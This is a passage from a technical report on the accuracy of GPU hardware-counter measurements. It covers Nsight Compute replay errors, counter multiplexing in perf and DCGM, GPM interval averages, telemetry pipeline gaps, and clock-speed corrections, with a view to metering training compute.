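$$\frac{N_{\text{hit}}^{(1)}}{N_{\text{all}}^{(2)}} = R^{(1)} \times \frac{N_{\text{all}}^{(1)}}{N_{\text{all}}^{(2)}}$$

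where $R^{(1)}$ is the true hit rate in pass 1. If pass 1 had 5% more accesses than pass 2, the reported rate is 5% too high in relative terms.

Checking for impossible values is therefore a poor way to detect this error. The reported hit rate exceeds 100% only if pass 1 makes more than $1/R^{(1)}$ times as many accesses as pass 2. For a kernel with a true hit rate of 98%, that means just over 2% more accesses, but at 80% it means over 25% more, and at 40% over 150% more. An engineer who sees 104% should also suspect the kernel's other multi-pass ratios, including those that look reasonable.

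A kernel that does a fixed calculation executes the same arithmetic instructions in every replay pass, so those counts should be identical, but cache hits, stalls and active cycles can vary. The instruction count can also vary if a kernel keeps checking a value until it changes, because the number of checks depends on how long the kernel waits.

Short kernels have the largest errors. At the start of a kernel the SMs are still filling with blocks, and at the end some have run out of work while others are still busy. If these two phases together vary by 1 microsecond from pass to pass, that is 20% of a 5-microsecond kernel but only 0.5% of a 200-microsecond one. The 38-microsecond kernel that Yao and colleagues used is not far above NVIDIA's 20-microsecond guideline, so it would be only moderately safe from these errors.

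Other activity on the chip also causes errors, and no arrangement of passes can remove them. The GPU's engines for copying data, driving a display and processing video share the L2 cache, DRAM and external links with the SMs. The DRAM counters cannot separate the engines' traffic from the kernel's. If a copy runs during one pass but not the next, a small kernel's memory figures can change substantially.

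The remedies depend on the cause:

- If the kernel is too short, the engineer can give it more data, so that the steady phase makes up most of the run. This works only if the larger problem uses the hardware in the same way as the original.
- If the counters for one metric come from different passes, the engineer can request fewer metrics at a time, as described earlier.
- If other engines interfere, the engineer can use a GPU that has no display attached and no other programs running.
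- If the work varies by nature, repeating the whole profile several times at least shows by how much.

Spreading the metrics over several GPUs saves time but may make the counts disagree more, because they then come from different chips as well as different executions. If there are more GPUs than groups of metrics, which NVIDIA allows, two or more GPUs collect the same group and the engineer can compare their counts.

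### Why replay cannot meter live work

Replay suits diagnosis because the engineer can choose what to measure and can wait for the results. A training program launches much the same kernels at every step, so a detailed profile of one step is useful for all the others. The profile may take two seconds for a kernel that runs for a millisecond, and the kernel may run with cold caches, but this hardly matters as long as the engineer knows about it. The engineer can usually study a slow kernel on a spare machine.

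A meter has to record work that happens once, while it happens. If it needed ten passes for every kernel, the GPU work in a three-month training run would take two and a half years, even without the time needed to copy memory. Training also runs on many GPUs that exchange results at every step, so a GPU that stopped to repeat its kernels would delay the others, and its communication kernels might never finish. Restarting the application for each pass would avoid some of these problems, but would require training the model ten times. Restarting a service that answers users' requests would require recording the requests and sending them again.

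Replay would also make it ambiguous how much compute was used. If a kernel does $10^{12}$ operations per execution, ten passes do $10^{13}$. The profiler reports the operations from one execution, while a meter that recorded everything the chip did would report the total for all ten. Both figures would be correct, so a rule about the compute used for training would have to specify which one to use.

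An inspector could still use replay away from the live system, for instance to count the operations a particular kernel performs and multiply that count by the number of launches. The estimate would hold only if the production kernels and their inputs matched those the inspector had tested.

A meter of total compute may not need replay, because it uses far fewer events than an engineer does. If all the events fit into one pass, the GPU can count them while each kernel runs normally, without saving and restoring memory or repeating the kernel. Nsight Compute would still be the wrong tool, since it runs kernels one at a time and limits clock speeds even for a single pass. If the events do not fit, a tool for live work has to switch the counter registers between them during the kernel's only run.

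## Multiplexing counters over time

To multiplex counters, a tool sorts the events into groups that each fit into the registers, counts one group for a short time, saves the counts and loads the next group. After counting every group, it starts another round. Because the tool counts each event for only part of the run, it scales up each count at the end to estimate the total for the whole run.

Linux's standard profiler, perf, does this on CPUs, usually switching groups 100 or 1,000 times a second. The perf wiki's *Linux kernel profiling with perf* gives the formula:

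$$\hat{N} = n \times \frac{t_{\text{enabled}}}{t_{\text{counted}}}$$

Here $n$ is the raw count, $t_{\text{enabled}}$ is the time for which the user wants a total, and $t_{\text{counted}}$ is the part of that time when the event had a register. If an event had a register for 250 ms of a one-second run and occurred 3 million times in those 250 ms, perf reports 12 million. A metric such as SM activity is already a fraction of time, so it needs no scaling. The tool reports the fraction from the counted time as the figure for the whole interval, which gives the same estimate as scaling would.

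### What the estimate assumes

The formula gives the right total only if the event was as frequent, on average, while it had no register as while it had one. If $r_{\text{counted}}$ and $r_{\text{uncounted}}$ are the event's average rates in those two parts of the run, the error is

$$\hat{N} - N = (t_{\text{enabled}} - t_{\text{counted}})\,(r_{\text{counted}} - r_{\text{uncounted}})$$

For steady work the two rates are almost equal, so multiplexing is very accurate. The perf wiki gives the example of a program that only runs an empty loop. The user asked perf to keep three separate counts of clock cycles, which was more than the processor's registers could hold at once, so each count had a register for about 75% of the run. The three estimates agreed to within about 0.05%.

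Bursts of activity are much harder to measure accurately with multiplexing. Suppose a GPU monitor measures tensor activity for 500 ms of each second and SM activity for the other 500 ms. During one second, the GPU is idle except for a 200 ms burst that keeps all its SMs and tensor cores busy, so the true value of both metrics is 20%. If the whole burst falls within the tensor measurement, the monitor reports 40% tensor activity, because the tensor cores were active for 200 of the 500 ms measured. It reports 0% SM activity, because the GPU was idle while SM activity was being measured.

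That pair of readings is impossible because a tensor core cannot work on an SM that has no warps. But if the burst comes half a second later, the monitor reports 40% SM activity and 0% tensor activity, which looks like an ordinary program that doesn't use the tensor cores.

A ratio of events counted in different groups has the same weakness as a ratio of events counted in different replay passes. In one of the perf wiki's examples, perf reports 0.679 instructions per clock cycle, although it counted instructions for 50% of the run and cycles for 67%. For at least a sixth of the run, it counted cycles but not instructions. The remedy is also the same, which is to put both events in one group.

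### More turns, burstier work

The size of the error depends on how many turns each group gets and how unevenly the event is spread over them. Suppose there are $G$ groups and $K$ rounds, all turns are equally long, and the tool shuffles the order of the groups in every round. Each group then covers one randomly chosen turn out of every $G$, and the tool multiplies its count by $G$. The estimate is right on average, with variance

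$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat{N}) = G^2 \sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k^2$$

where $s_k$ is the standard deviation of the event's true count across the $G$ turns of round $k$. In the example, the only round has 200 ms of activity in one turn and none in the other, so $s_1$ is 100 ms. The standard deviation of the estimate is 200 ms, or 20 percentage points of a one-second interval. This matches the two possible readings, 0% and 40%.

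If all the rounds are alike, with an average count of $m$ per turn and a standard deviation of $s$, the relative error is typically about

$$\frac{\sigma(\hat{N})}{N} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{K}} \times \frac{s}{m}$$

The ratio $s/m$ measures how bursty the work is. It is 1 in the example, so a single reading has a typical error of 100%. If a similar burst occurs every second, averaging over 100 seconds reduces the error to about 10%, and averaging over an hour reduces it to about 1.7%.

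A tool can also fit in more rounds by shortening its turns, but this helps only if the bursts last longer than the turns. With two groups and 10 ms turns, the 200 ms burst fills most of the rounds it overlaps, and those rounds add no error. The burst can be split unevenly between the groups only in the rounds where it starts and ends, and each of those adds an error of at most 10 ms. The reading must therefore lie between 18% and 22%. With 1 ms turns, it would lie between 19.8% and 20.2%.

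A burst much shorter than a turn is usually either counted in full or missed completely. If $B$ such bursts of equal size fall at random times, the relative error with $G$ groups is about $\sqrt{(G-1)/B}$, whatever the length of the turns. With a hundred bursts, the error is about 10% for two groups and 20% for five. For bursts of 0.1 ms, shortening the turns from 10 ms to 1 ms would barely reduce the error.

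Azimi, Stumm and Wisniewski (2005), in *Online Performance Analysis by Statistical Sampling of Microprocessor Performance Counters*, called many short bursts the pathological case for multiplexing. Their system switched groups inside the operating system, which kept overhead low enough to use turns of 100 microseconds, at about 2% on a 2 GHz processor. It also shuffled the groups in every round. With a fixed order, if each pass through a loop took exactly as long as a round, each group would measure the same part of the loop every time.

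Training a model is such a loop. Suppose each training step keeps the tensor cores busy for 100 ms and then exchanges data with other GPUs for 100 ms, and a monitor alternates between two counter groups every 100 ms. If the switches line up with the steps, the group that measures tensor activity could run only during the busy half of each step. The monitor would then report 100% tensor activity instead of 50%, and more rounds would not reduce the error. If each step takes 201 ms instead, the alignment shifts by 1 ms per step, and the readings swing from 100% to 0% and back about every 40 seconds, although every step is the same.

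### Groups and subgroups in DCGM

DCGM multiplexes automatically on GPUs that cannot count all the requested metrics together. According to NVIDIA's general guide, DCGM cannot collect SM activity or SM occupancy at the same time as tensor activity on the V100, a data-center GPU of the Volta generation, but it can collect all three together on the T4, a smaller GPU of the following generation. The impossible pair of readings described above could therefore in principle occur on the V100.

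A DCGM command lists the groups for a particular GPU. NVIDIA shows this result for the T4:

| Subgroup | Metrics |
|---|---|
| A.1 | SM activity, SM occupancy, tensor activity, FP32 activity |
| A.2 | FP64 activity |
| A.3 | FP16 activity |
| B.0 | DRAM activity |
| C.0 | PCIe traffic sent, PCIe traffic received |
| D.0 | Graphics engine activity |
| E.0 | NVLink traffic sent, NVLink traffic received |

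FP64, FP32 and FP16 activity are the fractions of cycles in which the circuits for 64-bit, 32-bit and 16-bit arithmetic were active. NVLink is NVIDIA's direct link between GPUs.

Metrics with different letters can always be collected together, probably because they come from different types of unit with their own registers. Within one letter, metrics in the same subgroup can be collected together, but different subgroups must be collected at different times. An operator can therefore watch SM activity, tensor activity, DRAM activity and PCIe traffic on a T4 without multiplexing. Adding FP64 activity makes collection alternate between A.1 and A.2, and adding FP16 activity brings in A.3. Some combinations must conflict for reasons other than a shortage of registers, because A.1 has room for four metrics, yet the two metrics for FP64 and FP16 activity cannot share a subgroup.

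NVIDIA does not give the length of a turn, the order of the groups or the expected error. It describes the method only as "statistically sampling the requested metrics", and notes that users may not notice it. If DCGM divides the time equally, it measures each metric in group A for a third of the time when a user requests all the T4's metrics. The possible error in a one-second reading then depends on whether that third is one long turn or many short ones.

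If the user requests readings too often, DCGM returns zeros for some of them, presumably because it has not yet measured that group of metrics. These zeros look the same as readings from an idle GPU. If tensor activity is steady at 60% but two out of three readings are zero because other groups were using the registers, the average of all the readings is 20%. Discarding the zeros would correct this average, but it would also discard any time when the GPU really was idle. When collection is paused, DCGM instead returns a special blank value, which software can distinguish from zero. On older GPUs, the safe choice is to request metrics from only one subgroup of each letter, or to accept less frequent readings.

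### What changed with Hopper

The general guide attributes multiplexing to "hardware limitations on the GPUs" without specifying which generations have them. According to NVIDIA's reference for DCGM's programming interface, metric groups can conflict on Ampere GPUs, such as the A100, and on older ones. On Hopper and newer GPUs, DCGM gets the metrics through GPM, the NVML counter interface, which captures them all together. DCGM still sorts them into groups, but only for convenience and consistency with older hardware.

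The two pages do not really conflict. The guide's examples of multiplexing come from the V100 and the T4, both older than Ampere, and its introduction mentions a command that shows "how older hardware groups counters". An A100 may need multiplexing for some combinations of metrics, while an H100 does not need it for any of the metrics that DCGM collects through GPM. A list of groups for an H100 therefore does not imply that DCGM has to multiplex them.

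GPM on an H100 offers a short, fixed list of metrics. *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports that they cover how busy the GPU, its SMs and its memory are, SM occupancy, the mix of ordinary and tensor instructions by number type, and traffic over PCIe and NVLink. NVIDIA does not explain the change, but the simplest explanation is that Hopper has enough registers to collect all of these metrics continuously. The H100 still cannot count everything at once, so an engineer who wants many of its other raw counters needs several passes.

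### Measured error on CPUs

Researchers have studied multiplexing mostly on CPUs, where perf and similar tools have long used it. A CPU core typically has two to ten programmable registers, while some Intel models offer more than 1,600 events, so the problem is much the same as on a GPU.

In *Tintin*, Li, Sudvarg and colleagues measured the error in perf's totals on an Intel server with four general registers per core. They ran programs from two standard benchmark suites and had perf count 24 events at once, switching every 4 ms. To get true counts for five events, they gave each in turn a register of its own for a whole run. perf's totals were wrong by 9.01% on average and by 53.27% in the worst case. On one benchmark, they also varied the length of the scheduling cycle between 1 and 15 ms, and perf's error was largest, 7.8%, at 15 ms. With 256 events, its error exceeded 20%. These results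 fit the theory, since longer turns and more groups both leave longer gaps between an event's turns.

Azimi and colleagues reported that their multiplexed counts were within 15% of complete ones. *CounterPoint* (Lindsay, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) examines how noise from multiplexing affects conclusions. It uses counters to test assumptions about how a processor works, such as that one kind of event should never outnumber another. For one such rule on an Intel Haswell processor, the noise grew with the number of active events, and once 19 were active, the researchers could no longer tell with 99% confidence whether the processor had broken the rule.

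*BayesPerf* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2021) reports much larger errors. With 35 events multiplexed on an Intel processor, the average error was 58%, measured against runs that counted four events at a time without multiplexing. Across 29 data-processing and machine-learning programs, perf's usual scaling gave average errors of 39.25% on an Intel system and 40.1% on an IBM system.

These figures are consistent with the 9% from Li and colleagues because they measure something different. Banerjee and colleagues aligned the series of readings over time from a multiplexed run with the series from a run without multiplexing, and measured the distance between them. Errors in opposite directions cancel in a total but not in this comparison. Suppose a burst like the one in the two-group example occurs every second and falls alternately in one group's turn and the other's. Each group then reports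 alternating readings of 40% and 0%. The true value is 20%, so every reading is wrong by 100%, but the average is correct. The larger figures matter for software that reacts to individual readings, such as a job scheduler, while the 9% is more informative for a meter that adds the readings up.

### Correcting the estimates

BayesPerf, a system by Banerjee and colleagues, reduces the error by using known relations between events. For example, in a simple processor, all DRAM traffic comes either from cache misses or from devices that access memory directly. If DRAM traffic is 1 GB and devices account for 360 MB of it, the other 640 MB must come from cache misses. At 64 bytes per miss, that is 10 million misses, which can be calculated even when no register is counting them.

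The system works in three steps:

1. It arranges the groups so that consecutive turns share an event or have events linked by a known relation. With three registers, it might count events a, b and c in one turn and a, d and e in the next.
2. While b has no register, it estimates b from b's own earlier readings and the current readings of a.
3. It reports a probability distribution for each event, so the user gets both a most likely value and a measure of its uncertainty. The uncertainty grows if the estimate has to pass through a long chain of related events.

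BayesPerf reduced the average error from 39.25% to 8.06% on the Intel system and from 40.1% to 7.6% on the IBM one. CounterMiner, an earlier method that removes outliers from the readings, reduced it only to between 28% and 30%. However, repeating an event in BayesPerf uses a register that could have counted a new one, and the method requires heavy calculation. When the calculation ran in software, reading a counter took about nine times as long as usual, so Banerjee and colleagues moved the calculation to a separate programmable chip, which cut the added delay to under 2%.

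Tintin, the system that Li and colleagues built, does not need to know how events are related. It tracks how much each event's rate varies and gives more register time to the events that vary most. In one second of a Go-playing program, for example, L1 cache misses fluctuated a lot while bus cycles barely changed, so bus cycles needed few turns. Let $u_i$ be the fraction of time that event $i$ has a register, $V_i$ the variance of its rate and $N_i$ its estimated count. With all events equally important, Tintin chooses the fractions that minimize

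$$\sum_i \frac{V_i}{N_i^2}\,(1-u_i)^2$$

subject to the $u_i$ adding up to no more than the number of registers. It also fills the gaps differently. Instead of applying one average rate to the whole run, it assumes that the rate changes in a straight line between one turn and the next.

In the test with 24 events, Tintin's average error was 2.91%, against 9.01% for perf and 8.80% for CounterMiner. It slowed the programs by 2.4% on average, compared with 1.9% for perf. Li and colleagues left BayesPerf out of the accuracy test because most events have no documented relation to others. They found that BayesPerf slowed programs by up to 31.3% without its special chip. Tintin's 2.91% error cannot be compared with BayesPerf's 8% to judge which method is more accurate, because the first is an error in totals and the second is an error in series of readings.

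Lindsay and colleagues calculate the range of values that several counts could jointly have, rather than trying to correct individual counts. If two events usually rise and fall together, a high value for one with a low value for the other is unlikely, even if each value is plausible by itself. Accounting for this makes the range narrower than treating each event separately, so they can use the data to rule out more wrong assumptions about the processor.

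Another option is to run the program several times, as in application replay, and line up the series of readings afterward. *Time Interpolation* (Mytkowicz, Sweeney and colleagues, 2007) improved this technique and proposed criteria for deciding when to trust it and when to trust multiplexing. Work on multiplexing continues. For example, Strand's thesis, *Adaptive Profiling via ML-Driven Hardware Counter Orchestration* (2026), treats the choice of which events to observe as a scheduling problem.

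### What carries over to GPUs

The error formulas apply to any counter that is active for only part of the time, including GPU counters. The percentages from the CPU studies apply less readily to GPUs. perf switches groups every few milliseconds, but how long DCGM spends on each group is unknown. The timing of GPU work also differs, with kernels that may last only tens of microseconds inside training steps that repeat for weeks.

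These corrections would be harder to apply to NVIDIA GPUs. BayesPerf depends on published descriptions of how a processor's events are related, and NVIDIA publishes little about its counters. A few relations follow from the definitions, such as the rule that tensor cores cannot be active on an SM without warps, but those would catch only large errors. Tintin doesn't need such descriptions, but it must control which group has the registers and for how long. Li and colleagues could change Linux to get that control, whereas DCGM makes these choices internally.

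Random multiplexing error matters less for a meter of total compute than the CPU figures suggest. Suppose every one-second reading has a typical error of 100%, as in the two-group example, and the errors are independent. A 90-day training run produces about 7.8 million readings, and the error in their sum is about 0.04%. Errors that always point the same way are a much greater concern. This could happen if the turns stay in step with the training loop, or if the owner times the work to avoid the turns. Whether DCGM shuffles its groups therefore matters more for a meter than how long the turns are, but NVIDIA does not say whether it shuffles them.

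There appears to be no published measurement of multiplexing error on a GPU. Wassermann and colleagues came closest by checking monitoring values against Nsight Compute, but they used H100s, where GPM makes multiplexing unnecessary. NVIDIA's load generator for DCGM would not reveal much either. In the guide's example on an A100, tensor activity stays between 92.7% and 93.2% for eleven consecutive readings, and when work is that steady, a counter gives the right value whichever turn it is measured in.

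A researcher could test DCGM's multiplexing for bias directly by running the same bursty program many times on a T4, requesting only tensor activity in half of the runs and adding FP64 and FP16 activity in the other half. Tensor activity would have a register all the time in the first case and share one in the second. If average tensor activity differed between the two sets by more than the normal variation between runs, the multiplexing would be biased for that program. If only the individual readings became more scattered, the error would be random and would average out over a long run.

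## Interval averages from DCGM and NVML

On an H100, DCGM does not have to multiplex its standard metrics, so the counts should be complete. Software can still introduce errors when it converts the counts to percentages, and gaps when it stores them.

### Point readings and interval averages

A point reading describes the GPU at a single moment. An interval average comes from a count that runs continuously: the tool reads the count twice and divides the increase by the time between the two readings. Suppose a GPU is idle except for one burst of 300 ms, and a tool reads it once a second:

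| Time | Point reading | Running count of busy time | Average since the last reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | Idle | 4,000 ms | |
| 11 s | Idle | 4,300 ms | 30% |
| 12 s | Idle | 4,300 ms | 0% |

The point readings miss the burst. If one had fallen within it, the GPU would have looked as busy as a GPU that had worked for the whole second. The interval average gives the right amount of work wherever the burst falls, but does not show whether there was one burst of 300 ms or thirty of 10 ms.

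NVIDIA's *Fields and Watches* distinguishes DCGM's gauges, such as temperature and power, from its cumulative counters, which a user has to read twice and subtract. Average power can also be calculated from a counter, because the GPU keeps a running total of the energy it has used. If the total rises by 24,000 joules in a minute, the average power was 400 watts, however much the power fluctuated.

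Wassermann and colleagues ran a short program on an H100 while nvidia-smi, NVIDIA's command-line monitoring tool, reported PCIe traffic every 90 seconds, both as ordinary readings and as averages from GPM, the NVML counter interface. The program finished 38 seconds before the next reading. The ordinary readings never exceeded 1 MB/s in either direction, while GPM reported averages of 13 MB/s from the GPU and 22 MB/s to it. At 22 MB/s, about 2 GB reached the GPU in those 90 seconds.

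### How GPM computes an average

NVIDIA introduced GPM in October 2022. According to NVIDIA's *GPM Functions*, a program uses it as follows:

1. The program creates two empty buffers and lists the metrics it wants.
2. It takes a first sample, which copies the current counts into one buffer.
3. It waits for more than 100 ms while the GPU continues its work.
4. It takes a second sample, which fills the other buffer.
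5. It passes both buffers to NVML, which computes the metrics from the differences between them.

For SM utilization, GPM's name for what DCGM calls SM activity, the calculation is presumably

$$U = 100 \times \frac{A_2 - A_1}{E_2 - E_1}$$

where $A$ is the running count of clock cycles in which an SM had work, averaged over the SMs, and $E$ is the running count of all cycles. If $E$ rises by 1.5 billion between the samples and $A$ by 450 million, SM utilization is 30%. Nothing has to happen on the software side between the samples, since the registers continue to count. Wassermann and colleagues conclude that GPM misses no spikes in load. They also saw no interference between GPM and other profiling tools such as DCGM and Nsight Compute, although operators normally have to pause DCGM's counter collection before they use Nsight Compute.

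The wait in step 3 is necessary because NVML refreshes the counts only about every 100 ms. GPM is therefore too coarse for studying individual kernels, but fast enough for monitoring.

Until recently GPM also returned only percentages and rates, not the counts behind them. Wassermann and colleagues still listed this as a limitation in January 2026. NVIDIA's *Change Log* for NVML lists "new GPM raw metrics" as added between versions 590 and 595. The current list in NVIDIA's *GPM Enums* includes running totals since the last reboot for SM cycles elapsed, SM cycles active, cycles of tensor activity and of each type of ordinary arithmetic, and bytes sent and received over PCIe and NVLink, but not for DRAM traffic or SM occupancy. Programs using older versions of NVML still get only percentages and rates.

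GPM readings from nvidia-smi can also appear under the wrong timestamp. In the PCIe test, the traffic should have appeared in the line for 17:19:36 but appeared in the next line, 90 seconds later. The amount was unaffected, but anyone matching readings to jobs by time could have assigned the traffic to the wrong job.

### Error at the edges of an interval

If NVML refreshes the counts every 100 ms, a sample can be up to 100 ms old. Suppose a tool takes samples at times $t_1$ and $t_2$, and the counts they contain are $a_1$ and $a_2$ old. The tool then measures the period from $t_1 - a_1$ to $t_2 - a_2$, which is slightly different from the one it intended. With $B(x, y)$ for the GPU's busy time between $x$ and $y$, the error in the measured busy time is

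$$B(t_1 - a_1,\, t_1) - B(t_2 - a_2,\, t_2)$$

The first term is work from before the interval that the tool wrongly includes, and the second is work at the end of the interval that it leaves out. Neither can exceed 100 ms, so the error lies between −100 and +100 ms. That is at most 0.17% of a one-minute interval and 10% of a one-second interval. If the GPU is busy throughout and the ages of the samples are random, the typical error is about 41 ms, or 0.07% of a one-minute interval.

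These errors largely cancel over a longer period, provided that the sample that ends one interval also starts the next. Any work left out at the end of one minute is then included in the following one. If $C_k$ is the count in sample $k$, the sum of $n$ consecutive differences is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} (C_k - C_{k-1}) = C_n - C_0$$

All the samples in between cancel, so the error in a day's total, summed over 1,440 one-minute intervals, is still at most 100 ms, about one part in a million.

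A tool that takes a new pair of samples for each minute does not have this advantage. If it waits 100 ms between the end of one interval and the start of the next, it misses about 0.17% of the time. These losses never cancel because they are all in the same direction.

The errors cancel exactly only for counts. Suppose two nominal 60-second intervals last 60.1 and 59.9 seconds, and the GPU is fully busy in the first and idle in the second. The true busy time is 60.1 seconds, but a tool that stores 100% and 0% and then multiplies each by 60 seconds gets 60.0 seconds. The remaining error is at most 100 ms for each change between full load and idle, and zero while the load is steady.

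### From the chip to a stored record

An operator who looks at a chart of GPU activity sees values that have passed through several programs, each with its own interval.

DCGM's background process, the host engine, collects metrics on a schedule. Other programs, called clients, request the metrics and intervals they want, and the default interval for counter metrics is one second. The host engine timestamps each value and keeps it in memory, subject to limits on the age or number of stored values. These values are lost when the host engine stops, so NVIDIA advises operators who need a permanent record to copy them to another system.

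According to NVIDIA's *DCGM Release Notes*, DCGM's early support for the H100 left some metrics blank for some intervals because version 3.1.7 deleted samples before using them. NVIDIA fixed this in version 3.1.8.

Operators often export the values with DCGM Exporter, an NVIDIA program that publishes them on a web page for a database such as Prometheus to read. NVIDIA's *DCGM Exporter* says the program collects values every 30 seconds by default. NVIDIA's *Collecting GPU Telemetry*, a guide to benchmarking, describes this as too infrequent for detailed work and sets the interval to 33 ms. That is below DCGM's 100 ms minimum for counter metrics, so about two out of three readings of SM activity would probably be repeats. The guide's sample output gives one GPU's memory temperature as 9,223,372,036,854,775,794 °C. This is presumably DCGM's code for a missing value, and storing it as a number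 would ruin any average that included it.

The exporter may not record every interval. It probably requests values from DCGM at its own 30-second interval, in which case each value is an average over the full 30 seconds. But if several clients request the same metric for the same GPU, the host engine collects it at the shortest interval requested. Suppose an engineer starts a second monitor that requests SM activity every second. DCGM then produces one-second averages, and if the exporter reads only the latest one every 30 seconds, the other 29 are not recorded. The stored values would look much the same as before but would cover only about 3% of the time.

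This would hardly change the long-term average for steady work, but for short bursts it has the same effect as multiplexing among 30 groups of counters, because each stored value covers only a thirtieth of the time it represents. By the previous section's formula for short bursts, a period with 1,000 randomly timed bursts would have a typical error of $\sqrt{29/1000}$, or about 17%. Full 30-second averages would not have this error.

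The database then reads the exporter's page on a schedule of its own. If it reads more often than the exporter updates, it stores some values twice, which does little harm. If it reads less often, values are lost. The intervals vary widely in practice:

- Convox, a platform for deploying applications, uses 15 seconds by default and allows up to five minutes, according to Convox's *dcgm scrape interval*. At five minutes, the database would store only one in ten of the exporter's 30-second averages.
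- The example configuration in Splunk's *Monitor NVIDIA Components* reads the exporter every 60 seconds, which would lose every other average if the exporter kept its default.
- Netdata's *Nvidia Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM)* recommends setting both intervals to the same value.
- LDMS's *dcgm_sampler* (2019), part of a monitoring system for supercomputers, reads DCGM directly and requires its own interval to match DCGM's.

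| Stage | Typical interval | Condition for keeping all the work |
|---|---|---|
| GPM | 100 ms between refreshes | Each sample ends one interval and starts the next |
| DCGM | 1 second | Clients collect the values before DCGM discards them |
| DCGM Exporter | 30 seconds | DCGM also averages over 30 seconds |
| Database | 15 to 60 seconds | The database reads at least as often as the exporter updates |

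Storing running totals avoids these conditions. A database that read a total only once an hour would lose the detail within the hour, but the difference between two readings would still include all the work done between them. NVIDIA's *DCGM Exporter Metrics* lists 13 such totals, including SM cycles, tensor cycles and PCIe bytes, but they are off by default. The default selection includes tensor and DRAM activity only as averages, while total energy use is a running total. A standard installation may therefore record all of a GPU's energy use but only part of its tensor activity. However, GPM's totals restart from zero at each reboot, so any work between the last stored reading and the reboot is lost.

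### Four weeks of readings at RWTH Aachen

The most detailed public test of GPM comes from RWTH Aachen University. Wassermann and colleagues recorded GPM metrics once a minute for four weeks on the university's CLAIX-2023 supercomputer while it ran users' normal jobs. The GPU part of the machine has 208 H100s, four in each of 52 nodes, which would produce about 8.4 million readings if none were missing.

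They compared four metrics with power consumption, which they calculated from the GPU's running total of energy:

| Metric | Source | Correlation with power |
|---|---|---|
| GPU utilization | nvidia-smi | 0.79 |
| GPU utilization | GPM | 0.86 |
| SM utilization | GPM | 0.95 |
| SM occupancy | GPM | 0.84 |

The first two rows are the most useful for comparing methods because both metrics are meant to show how much of the time the GPU was running anything. Squaring the correlations shows that a linear relationship accounts for 62% of the variation in power with nvidia-smi and 74% with GPM. The researchers attribute the difference to GPM using continuous counters while nvidia-smi uses samples. nvidia-smi also rounds to whole percentages, but an error of half a percentage point seems too small to explain much of the gap.

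SM utilization accounts for 90% of the variation, probably because it reflects how many SMs are busy, while GPU utilization can reach 100% with a single SM at work. Occupancy accounts for less, which is also plausible because a few warps can be enough to keep an SM's tensor cores running.

Some of the percentages looked wrong despite their close relationship with power. SM utilization and tensor utilization sometimes exceeded GPU utilization in the data. The researchers had expected SM utilization never to do so, since an SM cannot be busy while the GPU as a whole is idle.

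### Why a share of cycles is not a share of time

This is because GPU utilization is a share of time, while SM utilization is a share of clock cycles. NVIDIA's general guide defines SM activity as a fraction of time, but its benchmarking guide defines it as a ratio of cycles. The two definitions give the same value only if the clock speed is constant, and a GPU usually slows its clock when idle.

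Suppose every SM is busy for 30 seconds of a minute at 1,980 MHz, and the GPU is idle for the other 30 seconds at 345 MHz. The share of cycles in which the SMs were busy is

$$\frac{30 \times 1980}{30 \times 1980 + 30 \times 345} \approx 85\%$$

although they were busy for only 50% of the time. The idle half of the minute contributes few cycles, so it has little weight in the average. Fixing the clock at 1,980 MHz would remove the discrepancy, but Wassermann and colleagues reject this for normal operation because it increases energy use or reduces performance.

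Instead, they correct the values afterward. In their worked example, GPM reports an SM utilization of 0.30 and a GPU utilization of 0.60, and nvidia-smi provides ten readings of the clock during the interval: 2,000, 1,900, 1,800, 345, 1,900, 1,800, 900, 1,900, 1,800 and 2,000 MHz. The correction takes five steps:

1. Two of the ten readings, 345 and 900 MHz, are clearly from an inactive GPU. The clock was therefore low for about 20% of the time, at an average of 622.5 MHz.
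2. GPU utilization shows that kernels were running for 60% of the time. In the remaining 20%, the clock was high but no kernel was running. The researchers assume a clock of 2,000 MHz for this part, the highest documented frequency.
3. The eight high readings average 1,887.5 MHz. They cover both the 60% with kernels and the 20% without, so the clock during kernels, $f$, follows from $0.75f + 0.25 \times 2000 = 1887.5$, which gives 1,850 MHz.
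4. The average clock over the whole interval is $0.6 \times 1850 + 0.2 \times 622.5 + 0.2 \times 2000 = 1634.5$ MHz.
5. The number of active cycles divided by the number of cycles during kernels is

$$\frac{1634.5 \times 0.30}{1850 \times 0.60} \approx 0.44$$

The result is the average SM utilization while kernels were running, so it does not replace the original 0.30, which covers the whole interval. The corrected figure for the whole interval would be $0.44 \times 0.60$, or about 0.27. The clock speed correction alone therefore lowers the value from 0.30 to 0.27, and leaving out the 40% of the time without kernels then raises it to 0.44.

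The researchers then compared both versions with Nsight Compute. They used VeloxChem (a chemistry program), NVIDIA's version of the HPL linear-algebra benchmark, and programs from the SPEChpc 2021 suite, each on a single GPU. VeloxChem ran once, for about 27 minutes. They repeated the others until each job had lasted at least two hours, to have enough one-minute readings. The average differences from Nsight Compute, in percentage points, were:

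| Metric | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| SM utilization | 28.35 | 2.31 |
| SM occupancy | 8.74 | 0.95 |

The correction brought the values closer in every case. Nsight Compute measures only the time when kernels are running, while the uncorrected GPM value also includes idle time. The two would therefore differ even with a constant clock, so the 28 points should not be read as an error in GPM's counts. The corrected differences are a better guide to accuracy, and 2.31 points is a good result for a method that estimates clock speeds from occasional readings. Nsight Compute is also an imperfect reference, since by default it changes the clock speed and flushes the caches. The researchers consider one-minute data good enough for two-hour jobs in which the GPU is inactive for at most 20% of the time.

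Cycles are more useful than time for metering compute, because the amount of arithmetic a GPU does depends on how many cycles it is active. But a percentage of cycles has to be multiplied by the total number of cycles in the same interval. In the worked example, the SMs were active for an average of $0.30 \times 1634.5$ MHz, or 490 million cycles per second. Using the maximum clock of 2,000 MHz instead would give 600 million, which is 22% too high. Using just one of the ten clock readings could give anything from about 104 million to 600 million, because it multiplies an interval average by a point reading. The fleet-efficiency estimate described earlier, which uses the SM clock and tensor activity, could have the same problem if the clock varies within an interval. The new GPM totals avoid it because they give the number of active cycles directly.

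### Checking a reading against a known load

Operators can test the whole measurement chain with dcgmproftester, the load generator that NVIDIA supplies with DCGM. It runs kernels designed to load one part of the GPU for a set time. To test tensor activity, for example, it multiplies matrices of 16-bit numbers on the tensor cores. Meanwhile, operators watch the corresponding metric in a second window and compare it with the load.

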